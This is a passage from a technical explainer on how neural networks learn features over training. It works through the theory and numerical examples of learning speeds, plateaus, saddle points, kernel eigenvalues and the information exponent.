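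A weak correlation can also disappear in noise. The same 2018 paper considers a category of K items that tend to share L properties, hidden among N items and M properties in total. A shared property appears with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network's success depends on a quantity called the category's coherence,

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KL/√(NM).

If the coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, and the first factor is 1. The network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties, which has a coherence of 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 properties, which has a coherence of 0.71.

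### When the solution applies

Small random weights start out neither aligned with the modes nor equal across layers, but they come close to both early in training. While the weights are small, ab is negligible next to s, so τ da/dt ≈ sb and τ db/dt ≈ sa. The sum a + b then grows as exp(st/τ), while the difference a − b shrinks as exp(−st/τ). Saxe and colleagues simulated the full equations from small random weights, and the formula approximated the resulting curves reasonably well. Learning happened somewhat later than the formula predicted, because modes that are not yet perpendicular in the hidden layer interfere with each other.

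When the weights of the two layers differ greatly in size, all modes learn at nearly the same rate. Gradient flow keeps δ = a² − b² constant, so the speed factor a² + b² equals √(δ² + 4u²). If |δ| is much larger than the correlation strengths, this factor stays close to |δ| throughout training, and each mode approaches its final value exponentially. With δ = 10 and u starting near zero, the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both reach their half-way points at about t = 0.07. The network's output starts near zero, as it does with small weights, but the long delay and most of the ordering disappear. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for two-layer linear networks, with learning curves that change from S-shaped to exponential as the relative scale of the layers changes.

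Learning speed also depends on which layer starts with larger weights. Kunin and colleagues solved the case of a linear network with a single hidden unit. If the output weight starts much larger than the input weights, the network learns exponentially and its kernel barely changes. If the input weights start much larger, the output weight adjusts quickly, but the input weights turn slowly towards the right direction, so the network learns the target only after a long delay. In linear networks, fast learning of internal features therefore requires layers of similar scale. In nonlinear networks, however, the researchers found that starting weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up the learning of internal features.

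The network also can't learn more modes than it has hidden units. With ten hidden units and more than ten modes, the only stable end point is the one at which the network has learned the ten strongest modes. It never retains a weaker mode, even though that mode would help to reduce the loss.

### Deeper linear networks

For a linear network with D weight matrices, all starting at the same strength, Saxe and colleagues derived

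τ du/dt = D u^(2−2/D) (s − u).

Setting D = 1 gives exponential learning, and D = 2 gives the S-shaped curve above. With D = 3 and u₀ = 0.001, the half-way times are 2.37 for s = 4 and 9.14 for s = 1, compared with 1.04 and 3.45 for D = 2. The network still learns the strong mode first, but both modes take longer to start growing because u is a product of three small numbers.

The starting scale also matters more in deeper networks. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the half-way time of the weak mode when D = 2 but multiplies it by about 11 when D = 3. The learning time depends on the logarithm of u₀ with two matrices and on a power of u₀ with three.

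These comparisons use the same learning rate at every depth. Saxe and colleagues instead chose the fastest of twenty learning rates for each depth when they trained linear networks with between 3 and 100 layers of units on handwritten digits. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased. Theory predicts this limit for networks whose starting weights line up with the modes, and predicts that the extra delay in a very deep network is proportional to s/u₀.

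With the usual random initial weights, learning time kept growing with depth, because multiplying many random matrices shrinks most input patterns almost to nothing and greatly amplifies a few. When each layer started instead as a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every pattern, learning time stopped growing with depth.

### Beyond linear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a tanh network that had 32 hidden units. The network learned to map 32 uncorrelated input patterns to lists of 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. They tracked each mode during training by projecting the correlations between the network's inputs and outputs onto the modes of the task. The network's curves resembled the formula's, with strong modes rising before weak ones.

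The resemblance is limited evidence, because the researchers designed the task to have clear linear modes. They warned that the resemblance was probably "problem dependent". Tanh units are nearly linear for small inputs, so with small starting weights the formula should work best early in training. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) makes the stronger claim that experiments in the original work and later studies extended the result to deep nonlinear networks trained with SGD. The review *Neural networks* (2023) reports that training settings calculated for linear networks have also worked well in some nonlinear ones. But no linear theory can cover features that have no linear correlation with the target. For a parity of several coordinates, every entry of C is zero, so the theory has no modes to describe.

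The law does cover one widely used language method. Word2vec gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains the embeddings so that the dot product of two of them reflects how often the two words appear near each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation and restricted how it weights word pairs. Training then amounts to fitting a matrix M of relative co-occurrence. In the simplest weighting, if words i and j appear together with probability Pᵢⱼ and would do so with probability PᵢPⱼ by chance, the entry is

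Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

A pair that appears together as often as expected by chance gets 0, and a pair that appears together three times as often gets 1. The eigenvectors of M are the modes. An embedding's variance along a mode with eigenvalue m rises in an S-shaped curve from a small value v₀ to m, taking a time of about (1/m) ln(m/v₀). This is the 1/s law, because m is the correlation strength here, not a kernel eigenvalue.

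The researchers trained these simplified models on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English Wikipedia and found that training progressed much as it does in word2vec. Each of the strongest modes corresponded to a recognisable topic. Their derivation assumes very small starting weights but no special structure in the data, so it supports the law outside artificial tasks. But word2vec is a two-layer linear network, so the result doesn't show that the law holds with nonlinear units.

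### Why a second layer changes 1/λ to 1/√λ

Real inputs are rarely whitened. Suppose the inputs have variance γ along one direction, x is the coordinate in that direction, and the target is the feature z = x/√γ, which has variance one. Saxe and colleagues extended their solution to inputs whose directions of variation match the modes of the task. In that case, the equation for a mode becomes

τ du/dt = 2u(s − γu).

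The correlation strength is s = E[zx] = √γ, and learning finishes when u = 1/√γ. Writing p = √γ u for the learned share gives

τ dp/dt = 2√γ p(1 − p).

A one-layer model of the same task follows τ dp/dt = γ(1 − p), so it takes a time of order 1/γ, compared with 1/√γ for the two-layer network.

Low variance in an input direction slows learning in two ways. The target correlates less with the input, so the gradient is smaller, and the final weight has to be larger to make up for the small input. In the one-layer model, the weight initially changes at a rate of √γ and has to change by 1/√γ, which takes a time of order 1/γ. In the two-layer network, the product of the weights grows exponentially at a rate proportional to √γ, so the learning time grows only logarithmically with the size of that change.

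With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, reducing γ from 1 to 0.01 increases the half-way time about 13-fold in the two-layer network, from 3.45 to 46, and 100-fold in the one-layer model, from 0.69 to 69. Without the logarithmic factor, the two-layer increase would be 10-fold.

In an ordinary fully connected network trained in the lazy regime, the eigenvalue λ of a feature like z is roughly proportional to γ, so learning time scales as 1/λ in lazy training and 1/√λ in rich training. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) applies the lazy law to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and shows that a gap in the kernel's eigenvalues produces a gap in learning times. A 100-fold gap in eigenvalues produces a 100-fold gap in learning times under the lazy law, but would produce only a 10-fold gap under the square-root law.

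### Calculating eigenvalues from the data

The argument so far covers only features of degree one, such as z. Testing the square-root law on more complicated features requires their eigenvalues. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximate formula for them that doesn't require building the kernel matrix.

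It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, whose values don't change when both inputs rotate together. The neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks are of this kind. For inputs of equal length, such a kernel has an expansion

K(x, x′) = Σ (cₗ/l!) (x·x′)ˡ,

where the sum runs over the degrees l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The coefficients cₗ depend on the network's design and on the typical length of the inputs.

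The data enter through their principal directions, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Let γᵢ be the variance along direction i, and let zᵢ be the coordinate in that direction, scaled to variance one. The features are Hermite polynomials, a family that begins with 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, and products of these polynomials in different directions. Under a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, they are uncorrelated with each other and, apart from the constant, have variance one. A feature of total degree l that uses direction i to the power αᵢ has the approximate eigenvalue

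λ = cₗ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

The eigenvalue of z₁ is thus c₁γ₁, that of the square of z₁ is c₂γ₁², and that of z₁z₂ is c₂γ₁γ₂.

The simplest case, with one input direction, shows where the formula comes from. The degree-l term of the kernel corresponds to the feature xˡ, whose contribution is proportional to cₗγˡ. If each contribution is much smaller than the one before, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the constant function and the second largest to x. The third belongs to x² with its overlap with the constant removed, because eigenfunctions must be uncorrelated. This gives a multiple of z² − 1, the Hermite polynomial of degree two. The researchers proved that the formula becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits. One is a very wide Gaussian kernel, which falls off slowly with the distance between inputs, and the other is a kernel whose coefficients cₗ shrink very quickly.

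Outside these limits, the formula rests on three conditions:

- The coefficients must shrink fast enough that cₗ is much larger than γ₁cₗ₊₁, where γ₁ is the largest variance. When the researchers made a Gaussian kernel too narrow, which breaks this condition, the predicted eigenvalues were badly wrong.
- For some kernels, including those of ReLU networks, the variance must be spread over many directions so that inputs have similar lengths. The measure is (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², which equals 10 for ten directions of equal variance. A value of about 20 was usually enough.
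- The data must be close enough to Gaussian. The formula worked best on small colour photographs, less well on photographed house numbers and handwritten digits, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics.

The last condition is imprecise because the researchers had no exact measure of how close to Gaussian is close enough. It is still encouraging that the formula worked better on the more complex image datasets than on the simpler ones. The researchers mainly used the formula to predict how many examples kernel regression needs, rather than how many steps a network needs.

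### The test on ReLU networks

To measure training time, Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers, each 8,192 units wide. Some networks received Gaussian inputs with 200 coordinates of unequal variance, and others received images from CIFAR-5m, a large collection of small colour pictures. Each target was a single Hermite polynomial, learned by a separate network. They trained each network by online SGD, with batches of 1,024 examples, until the mean squared error reached 0.1. The targets have variance one, so if all the remaining error is along the feature, the network has learned 1 − √0.1, or about 68%, of it.

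They calculated λ from the kernel at initialisation and compared it with the training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. On both kinds of data, training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2). A feature with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller therefore took about 100 times as long to learn.

The eigenvalues of the kernel at initialisation predicted the learning times even though these networks were in the rich regime, but the exponent was 1/2 instead of the lazy regime's 1. The researchers checked that the networks were in the rich regime by examining the first layer's weights, which had grown mainly along the directions that the target used.

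Dividing the network's output by a small constant made training lazy, with an exponent of about 1, as kernel theory predicts. Dividing it by a very large one gave an exponent of about 0.4, which the researchers suspect depends on other settings. The exponent of 1/2 was more stable. It stayed the same when they varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and input variances one at a time, although making the network shallower changed the training time by a constant factor. They ran each of these checks only once because results had varied little across three runs of the main experiments.

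To see how the eigenvalue formula and the two laws work together, suppose two of the input directions have variances γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.1, and the kernel's coefficients are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5. These numbers are invented and meet the first condition only loosely, since c₁ is just four times γ₁c₂. The table gives learning times relative to that of z₁, where "square" means the Hermite polynomial of degree two.

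| Feature | Eigenvalue λ | Lazy time (1/λ) | Rich time (1/√λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of z₁ | 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 | 4 | 2 |
| z₂ | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Square of z₂ | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 100 | 10 |

The network learns the square of the high-variance direction before the low-variance direction, because the difference in variance outweighs the difference in degree. Spectral bias would suggest the opposite order, since a square varies faster than a straight line. The network learns the features in the same order in both regimes, but the slowest feature takes 100 times as long as the fastest in the lazy regime and only 10 times as long in the rich regime.

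The linear theory explains the exponent of 1/2 only for features of degree one, and for squares and products the exponent is still only an experimental result. The experiments used plain SGD, and an optimiser that evens out the speeds of different modes could change the exponent. Each network also had only one feature to learn. The measured times might not hold in a single network that had to learn all five features in the table, because the features would share the same hidden units.

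## Plateaus and saddle points: why features often arrive one at a time

When a network starts with small weights, its loss often falls in steps. The loss stays almost level for a long stretch, called a plateau, then drops sharply and levels off again. In a two-layer linear network, each drop happens when one mode reaches the steep part of its S-shaped curve. Networks with ReLU units, convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) or attention can also learn in steps, although the formulas for linear networks don't cover them.

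### Why small weights put a network near a saddle point

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is abx. If the target is sx, with s > 0, and x has variance one, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Its gradient is −b(s − ab) with respect to a and −a(s − ab) with respect to b, so both are zero when a = b = 0. This point is a saddle point because setting both weights to a small value such as 0.1 lowers the loss, while setting them to 0.1 and −0.1 raises it.

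In larger networks, too, each layer's gradient contains the other layers' weights as factors, so the origin is usually a saddle point. A network with small random initial weights starts close to this point, where the gradient is tiny and the loss hardly falls.

The weights grow faster in some directions than in others. In a two-layer linear network, the weights along a mode with correlation strength s grow roughly as exp(st), where t is training time. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calculates how far this separates the modes. If the weights start at size ε and the strongest mode has strength s₁, then by the time that mode's weights reach size 1, the weights along a mode with strength s have reached only about ε^(1 − s/s₁). With ε = 0.001 and s₁ = 4, that is 0.006 for a mode with s = 1 and 0.18 for one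 with s = 3. With ε = 0.000001, the two values fall to 0.00003 and 0.03. The smaller the starting weights, the more closely the network's path away from the saddle point follows the strongest mode alone.

Once the network has fitted that mode, the gradient along it vanishes. The weights along the other modes are still tiny, so their gradients are tiny too, and the network is near a second saddle point. The strongest remaining mode then grows fastest, and the process repeats. Theorists call this sequence saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

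### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang and colleagues give a more general explanation of these saddle points that doesn't depend on linear modes. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached its best fit, so its gradient is zero. Adding a second unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged, and in most common designs the new unit's gradient is also zero. The best one-unit solution is therefore also a point of zero gradient in the two-unit network. If a second unit could reduce the loss further, this point is usually a saddle. Adding more units in the same way shows that a wide network contains the best solutions of all narrower ones.

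Splitting a unit has the same effect. A hidden unit with an output weight of 3 can become two units that both have the original's incoming weights, with output weights of 1 and 2. The network's output doesn't change, and the gradients stay at zero.

The network also behaves like a narrower one as it moves between saddle points. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A network of 100 units with 98 at zero therefore behaves like a network of two units however long it trains. Mathematicians call the set of such weight settings an invariant manifold, because gradient flow that starts on it never leaves it.

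Random starting weights never lie exactly on such a manifold, but they can lie close to one. If only one new unit grows as the network leaves a saddle point, the network stays close to the manifold with one more effective unit. It then approaches the best solution with that many units, which is the next saddle point. Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddle points and manifolds exist, but their argument that training follows this path is partly heuristic.

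Their account also defines a function as simple if a network of the given design needs few units to express it, a definition that does not refer to learning speed. These units are modes in a linear network, kinks in a ReLU network and attention heads in an attention model.

One experiment tested whether networks learn simple functions first on real images by training linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart. The loss fell in two drops. At each drop, a different singular value of the first layer's weight matrix grew from near zero. The third-largest stayed near zero, so the matrix had an effective rank of two despite the 1,000 units. The second plateau was longer for digit pairs that are harder to distinguish. The relevant correlation strength was 3.90 for 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, and in a linear network a weaker correlation makes the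 plateau longer.

In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that when a two-layer classifier with ReLU-like activations starts with very small weights, the units that matter cluster in a few directions early in training. These directions depend on the data but not on the number of units, and the network then behaves like a much smaller one. However, several clusters can grow at the same time, so such a network doesn't always add its units one by one.

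### Two causes of staggered learning

Saddle points alone don't explain why features arrive separately. If all the missing features grew at the same speed, the network would leave the origin and learn them all in a single drop in the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that the separation comes from the data in linear networks, but from random differences between the initial weights in some other networks.

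When the singular values are unequal, the strongest mode grows fastest in every hidden unit of a linear network, so all the units turn towards it together.

In a quadratic network, each hidden unit squares its weighted input and contributes v(u·x)² to the output. The gradient for the output weight v is proportional to the square of the incoming weights u, and the gradient for u is proportional to v times u. If all of a unit's weights are about the same size, they therefore grow at a rate proportional to the square of that size. The simplest equation of this kind is

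dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

Suppose one unit starts at v₀ = 0.010 and another at 0.008. At t = 99 the larger one reaches 1/(100 − 99) = 1, while the smaller one is only at 1/(125 − 99) = 0.038, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to 26. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, both units would have grown by the same factor, and the smaller one would be at 0.8 when the larger one reached 1.

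Smaller starting weights widen the gap. If the two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the smaller one has reached only 0.004 when the larger one reaches 1. One unit therefore fits a feature while the rest are still close to zero, and the network stalls until another unit grows.

The same mechanism applies to linear self-attention. Most language models are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. It has several heads, each with its own weights. The linear version leaves out a normalising step. A head's contribution to the output depends on the product of three sets of weights, as a quadratic unit's does.

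To test whether the causes differ, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of network on tasks with three singular values, varying the number of units and how unequal the singular values were.

| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Less unequal singular values | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
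| Equal singular values | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus shorten but remain |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence that features arrive one at a time for two separate reasons. Equal singular values remove the only source of separation in a linear network, but attention heads still start with different weights.

The effect of extra heads also follows from the equation dv/dt = v². Suppose five units start at evenly spaced values from 0.002 to 0.010. The two largest would reach size 1 at t = 99 and t = 124 if they didn't affect each other. With ten units evenly spaced from 0.001 to 0.010, the second-largest starts at 0.009 and arrives at t = 110. More random draws leave smaller gaps between neighbouring values, so the second unit follows the first sooner. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a related result for parities: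 an idealised learner with a more varied set of starting units needs fewer examples before the gradient reveals the target.

### The size and arrangement of the starting weights

The plateaus gradually shorten as the initialisation scale increases, because the network passes less close to the saddle points. Zhang and colleagues found that at intermediate scales the plateaus in the loss curve became faint, but the network still learned roughly the same sequence of increasingly complex solutions.

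Plateaus don't strictly require small weights. In one experiment, a linear network started with large weights arranged so that it behaved almost like a narrower network. The loss fell exponentially at first, since the network was far from any saddle point, and then went through plateaus and sharp drops. The plateaus arose because the network started near an invariant manifold.

When a network started near the manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task required, its loss fell quickly and exponentially, with no plateau. Its final weights still had the low-rank structure typical of rich training. So although exponential loss curves are common in the lazy regime, they don't prove that a network is in it.

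### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turned this picture into an algorithm that predicts the timing and size of each drop. It applies to two-layer networks with small starting weights, and it divides the hidden units into dormant units, whose weights are too small to affect the output, and active units, whose weights have grown large enough to fit part of the target.

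During a plateau, the active units have settled and the remaining error, r(x) = y(x) − f(x), stays nearly constant. Each dormant unit then evolves independently of the others. Its progress depends on its utility,

U = E[fᵢ(x) · r(x)],

where fᵢ(x) is the unit's contribution to the output when its weight vector is scaled to length one. Utility measures how well the unit's output matches what the network still gets wrong. Gradient flow turns the unit towards directions with higher utility and, when utility is positive, lengthens its weight vector.

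The length ℓ grows according to

dℓ/dt = κ ℓ^(κ−1) U,

where κ counts the weights that multiply together in the unit's contribution. It is 2 for a linear or ReLU unit and 3 for a quadratic unit or a simple attention head. With κ = 2 the length grows exponentially, and with κ = 3 it follows the dv/dt = v² pattern.

A unit jumps, or becomes active, when its length reaches about 1. If its utility U is constant, solving the equation gives a jump time of ln(1/ℓ₀)/(2U) for κ = 2 and (1/ℓ₀ − 1)/(3U) for κ = 3, where ℓ₀ is the starting length. In general the utility changes as the unit turns, so the algorithm integrates κU over time. The unit jumps when this integral reaches ln(1/ℓ₀) for κ = 2, or (ℓ₀^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) for κ > 2.

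With U = 0.5 and ℓ₀ = 0.01, the jump time is 4.6 for κ = 2 and 66 for κ = 3. Halving the starting length raises these times to 5.3 and 133. Random variation in the starting weights therefore changes the jump time a little when κ = 2 and a lot when κ = 3, which is consistent with the two causes Zhang and colleagues give.

After a jump, the algorithm adjusts all the active units together until the loss stops falling. An active unit can shrink and become dormant again during this step. The algorithm then recalculates the error, which gives the dormant units new utilities, and waits for the next jump.

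For linear networks, the algorithm tracks directions shared by all the units instead of individual units. The highest utility is half the largest remaining singular value s, so the jump time is ln(1/ℓ₀)/s, which matches the 1/s law. For a linear attention model that learns to do regression from examples in its input, the highest utility is proportional to the square of the input variance in a direction. Heads of equal length therefore take four times as long to learn a direction with half the variance.

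Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights shrink to zero, the algorithm matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own pair of weights. For other networks, the evidence is mainly that the algorithm's predictions match simulations.

### Modular addition

The main new application is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 20, for example, 15 + 8 = 3. Researchers had found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, but no theory had explained the order in which the waves appear.

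Kunin and colleagues used a fixed list of 20 values, called the template. To represent a number, they shifted the template by that many places, wrapping around at the end. The network received the shifted templates for a and b and had to produce the template shifted by a + b. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and each wave's Fourier coefficient measures how large that wave is.

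For quadratic units, they proved that utility is highest when a unit's weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient, and that this maximum is proportional to the cube of that coefficient. Halving the coefficient therefore cuts the maximum by a factor of eight, and a dormant unit of the same length takes at least eight times as long to activate. Once the active units have fitted the largest wave, its frequency drops out of the utility function, which otherwise keeps the same form. The dormant units then align with the next-largest wave.

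They tested this with 18 hidden units and a template made of three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order from largest coefficient to smallest, and the algorithm closely tracked the size of each wave in the output throughout training. Their formula gives successive loss drops of 5, 1.25 and 0.31, so learning the first wave removes 76% of the initial loss.

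The largest waves in this test also had the lowest frequencies, so spectral bias could equally explain the order in which the network learned them. But reordering the 20 coordinates can turn waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5 into waves of frequency 3, 9 and 5 without changing their coefficients. The full set of addition problems stays the same, and random starting weights treat every coordinate alike, so training would proceed as before. The network would now learn frequency 9 before frequency 5, so in this task the order depends on the size of the coefficients, not on the frequencies.

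### A late feature need not be weaker or more complex

In linear self-attention, features of equal strength (equal singular values) still arrive at different times, and the random starting weights determine which comes first. A weaker feature can even arrive first by chance. Suppose two units grow according to dv/dt = sv², where v is the unit's size and s is the strength of the feature it points towards. The first starts at v = 0.010 with s = 1, and the second at v = 0.008 with s = 1.2. The first reaches size 1 at t = 99 and the second at t = 103, even though the second unit's feature is stronger. Units also turn towards stronger features as they grow, so such reversals are likely only between features of similar strength.

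The data determine the order in which a linear network learns features, but a weakly correlated feature can reduce the loss more than a strongly correlated one. Suppose a network has two outputs with targets z₁ and 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated features of variance one. They come from input coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.04, so the correlation strengths are 1 and 2 × √0.04 = 0.4. With the starting value u₀ = 0.001 used earlier, the network has half learned z₁ at t = 3.45 and z₂ at t = 11.5. Yet learning z₂ reduces the loss by 2, four times as much as learning z₁.

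A late feature isn't necessarily more complex either. The network as a whole uses more effective units after each drop, but the newest feature may be no more complex than the earlier ones. In modular addition, for example, six units are enough to fit a wave of any frequency. So if training ends during a plateau, the missing features could be as simple and useful as those already learned.

### Where the steps disappear

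The argument fails for tanh networks after the first drop in loss. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so two units whose incoming weights point in the same direction can merge into one. Tanh units don't scale this way, so two with incoming weights of different lengths compute different functions. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the units line up at first as they do in a linear network, but as the weights grow, nothing keeps the network effectively narrow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. Networks whose units compute z·tanh(z), which is close to z² near zero, did learn in steps, so a smooth activation function doesn't by itself prevent stepwise learning.

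A linear network with a single output also has no later plateaus, but for a different reason. One effective unit can express any linear function with one output, so training encounters no further saddle points after it leaves the origin.

Many practical networks have smooth loss curves, and Kunin and colleagues accept that their theory may apply only in some regimes. They also suggest that a smooth curve may be the sum of many small steps. If a thousand features each account for 0.1% of the loss and are learned at different times, no single drop is visible. This explanation is plausible, but a lazy network also has a smooth loss curve, so we could only distinguish the two cases by measuring the learning curve of each feature.

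### Deep networks

The saddle points and invariant manifolds exist at any depth, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the path between them only for two-layer networks. At the end of 2025, they reported that the full sequence from small starting weights had been proved only for diagonal linear networks. Their simulations of deeper linear, ReLU and attention networks also showed learning in steps. In four-layer networks, adding connections that bypass some layers sped up learning, because the weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew.

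For deep ReLU networks, proofs cover only the first escape. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the direction in which the loss falls fastest as the weights leave the origin. They proved that in this direction the deeper layers have nearly rank-one weight matrices, meaning that one singular value dominates. In layer l, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows at least as fast as l^(1/4), so the guaranteed factor only doubles from layer 1 to layer 16.

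The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds this direction. In a small test with eight data points on a circle, the best direction with rank-one weights had an escape speed of 0.414, while one with a rank-two first layer reached 0.5. Wider networks more often found a direction with an escape speed above 0.414. Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits and saw two saddle points. One dominant singular value appeared in every layer after the first escape, and a second appeared later in training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four. It is still a conjecture that deep ReLU networks go on to visit further saddle points in order of complexity.

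Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activation functions that pass through zero with a positive slope, including tanh. They considered networks with one output in which the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size. The escape time depends on r and on Γ, the length of the vector E[yx] of correlations between the target and the inputs:

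- For r = 1, it is proportional to 1/Γ.
- For r = 2, it is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ.
- For r ≥ 3, it is proportional to 1/(Γε^(r−2)).

Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 thus makes the plateau 1.5 times as long when two layers are small, 10 times as long when three are, and 100 times as long when four are. Adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constant of proportionality. The researchers set this constant using one escape time measured on handwritten digits, and the formula then closely predicted escape times for other targets, other starting scales and a set of colour photographs.

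Their theory also describes a case in which features don't arrive one at a time. If the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, the network first learns a single linear function that correlates with all of them, and its correlations with the separate features grow in fixed proportion. Features can also cancel each other. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and two equally strong features depend on directions 90° apart. Increasing the angle to 170° makes Γ about eight times smaller and the plateau about eight times longer, although neither feature is weaker. In 18 simulated conditions, the formula's average error was under 1%, while versions that ignored the angles between features were wrong by 38% to 49%.

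Rawal and DeWeese don't predict what happens after the first escape, when the network still has to learn the nonlinear parts of the features. Their formula also requires Γ to be greater than zero. If the target has no linear correlation with any input, as with a parity of several coordinates, the network needs another way to leave the plateau.

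## The order of correlation: features that show only in combinations

Suppose each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of four of them, y = x₁x₂x₃x₄. Knowing any one, two or three of the four doesn't help to predict y, because the product of the rest is equally likely to be +1 or −1. SGD can still learn this target, but it needs far more steps than it would for a single coordinate.

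### Why the first gradient is tiny

A hidden unit computes σ(w·x), where σ is its activation function and the entries of w start at about 1/√d. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent changes w₁ at a rate proportional to E[y σ′(w·x) x₁]. Because x₁² = 1, this equals E[x₂x₃x₄ σ′(w·x)]. If we expand σ′ as a power series in w·x, a term averages to zero unless it contains x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the largest term that does is proportional to w₂w₃w₄, which is about d^(−3/2). For a coordinate outside the product, such as x₅, the largest surviving term is proportional to w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅, or about d^(−5/2).

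With d = 100, the rates are about 0.001 for the four relevant coordinates and 0.00001 for the others. If the target were a single coordinate, the rate would be about 1. The weak signal is also hard to detect, because the gradient from one example has a size of about 1 and an almost random sign. Detecting an average of 0.001 in noise of size 1 takes about (1/0.001)² examples, which is a million, or d³.

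### The information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, turned this kind of estimate into a theorem. Their inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance one, and in the simplest case the target is f(v·x), which depends on a single unknown direction v of length one. The learner is one unit, f(w·x), with the same f. Online SGD adjusts w and rescales it to length one after every step.

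The learning time depends on how f correlates with the Hermite polynomials, which for a standard Gaussian z are uncorrelated with each other and have a mean square of one:

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, and so on.

Any f with a finite mean square is a weighted sum of the normalized Hermite polynomials hⱼ, f = Σ uⱼhⱼ, with coefficients uⱼ = E[f(z)hⱼ(z)]. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which uⱼ is nonzero.

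The exponent is 1 for z, z³, ReLU and the sigmoid, which all have a linear correlation with z. It is 2 for z² and the absolute value of z, which are symmetric about zero and so have no linear correlation with z. It is 3 for z³ − 3z. Polynomials of the same degree can therefore have different exponents. Both z³ and z³ − 3z have degree 3, but z³ correlates with z, since E[z³ · z] = 3, and subtracting 3z cancels that correlation.

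### How long the search takes

Let m = v·w be the overlap between the unit's direction and the target's. It starts at about d^(−1/2), because w has length one and its squared length is spread over d directions. Hermite polynomials make the loss easy to calculate, since E[hᵢ(v·x)hⱼ(w·x)] equals m^j when i = j and zero otherwise. Apart from a constant for noisy labels, the mean squared error is

2 Σ uⱼ²(1 − m^j).

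While m is small, the lowest power dominates. The loss then falls in proportion to m^k, and its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). On average, each example raises the overlap by about

Δm = ηc m^(k−1),

where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. If k = 1, the overlap rises at a steady rate, so ηn has to reach about 1, where n is the number of examples. If k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially and ηn has to reach about ln d. If k is 3 or more, growth is so slow at the start that ηn has to reach about d^((k−2)/2).

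A higher learning rate would shorten the search, but noise limits the rate. Each example also moves the overlap by a random amount of about η, and after n examples these movements add up to about η√n. This total must stay below the starting overlap of about d^(−1/2), so η can be at most about 1/√(nd). At that rate, ηn = √(n/d). Setting this equal to d^((k−2)/2) gives n = d^(k−1).

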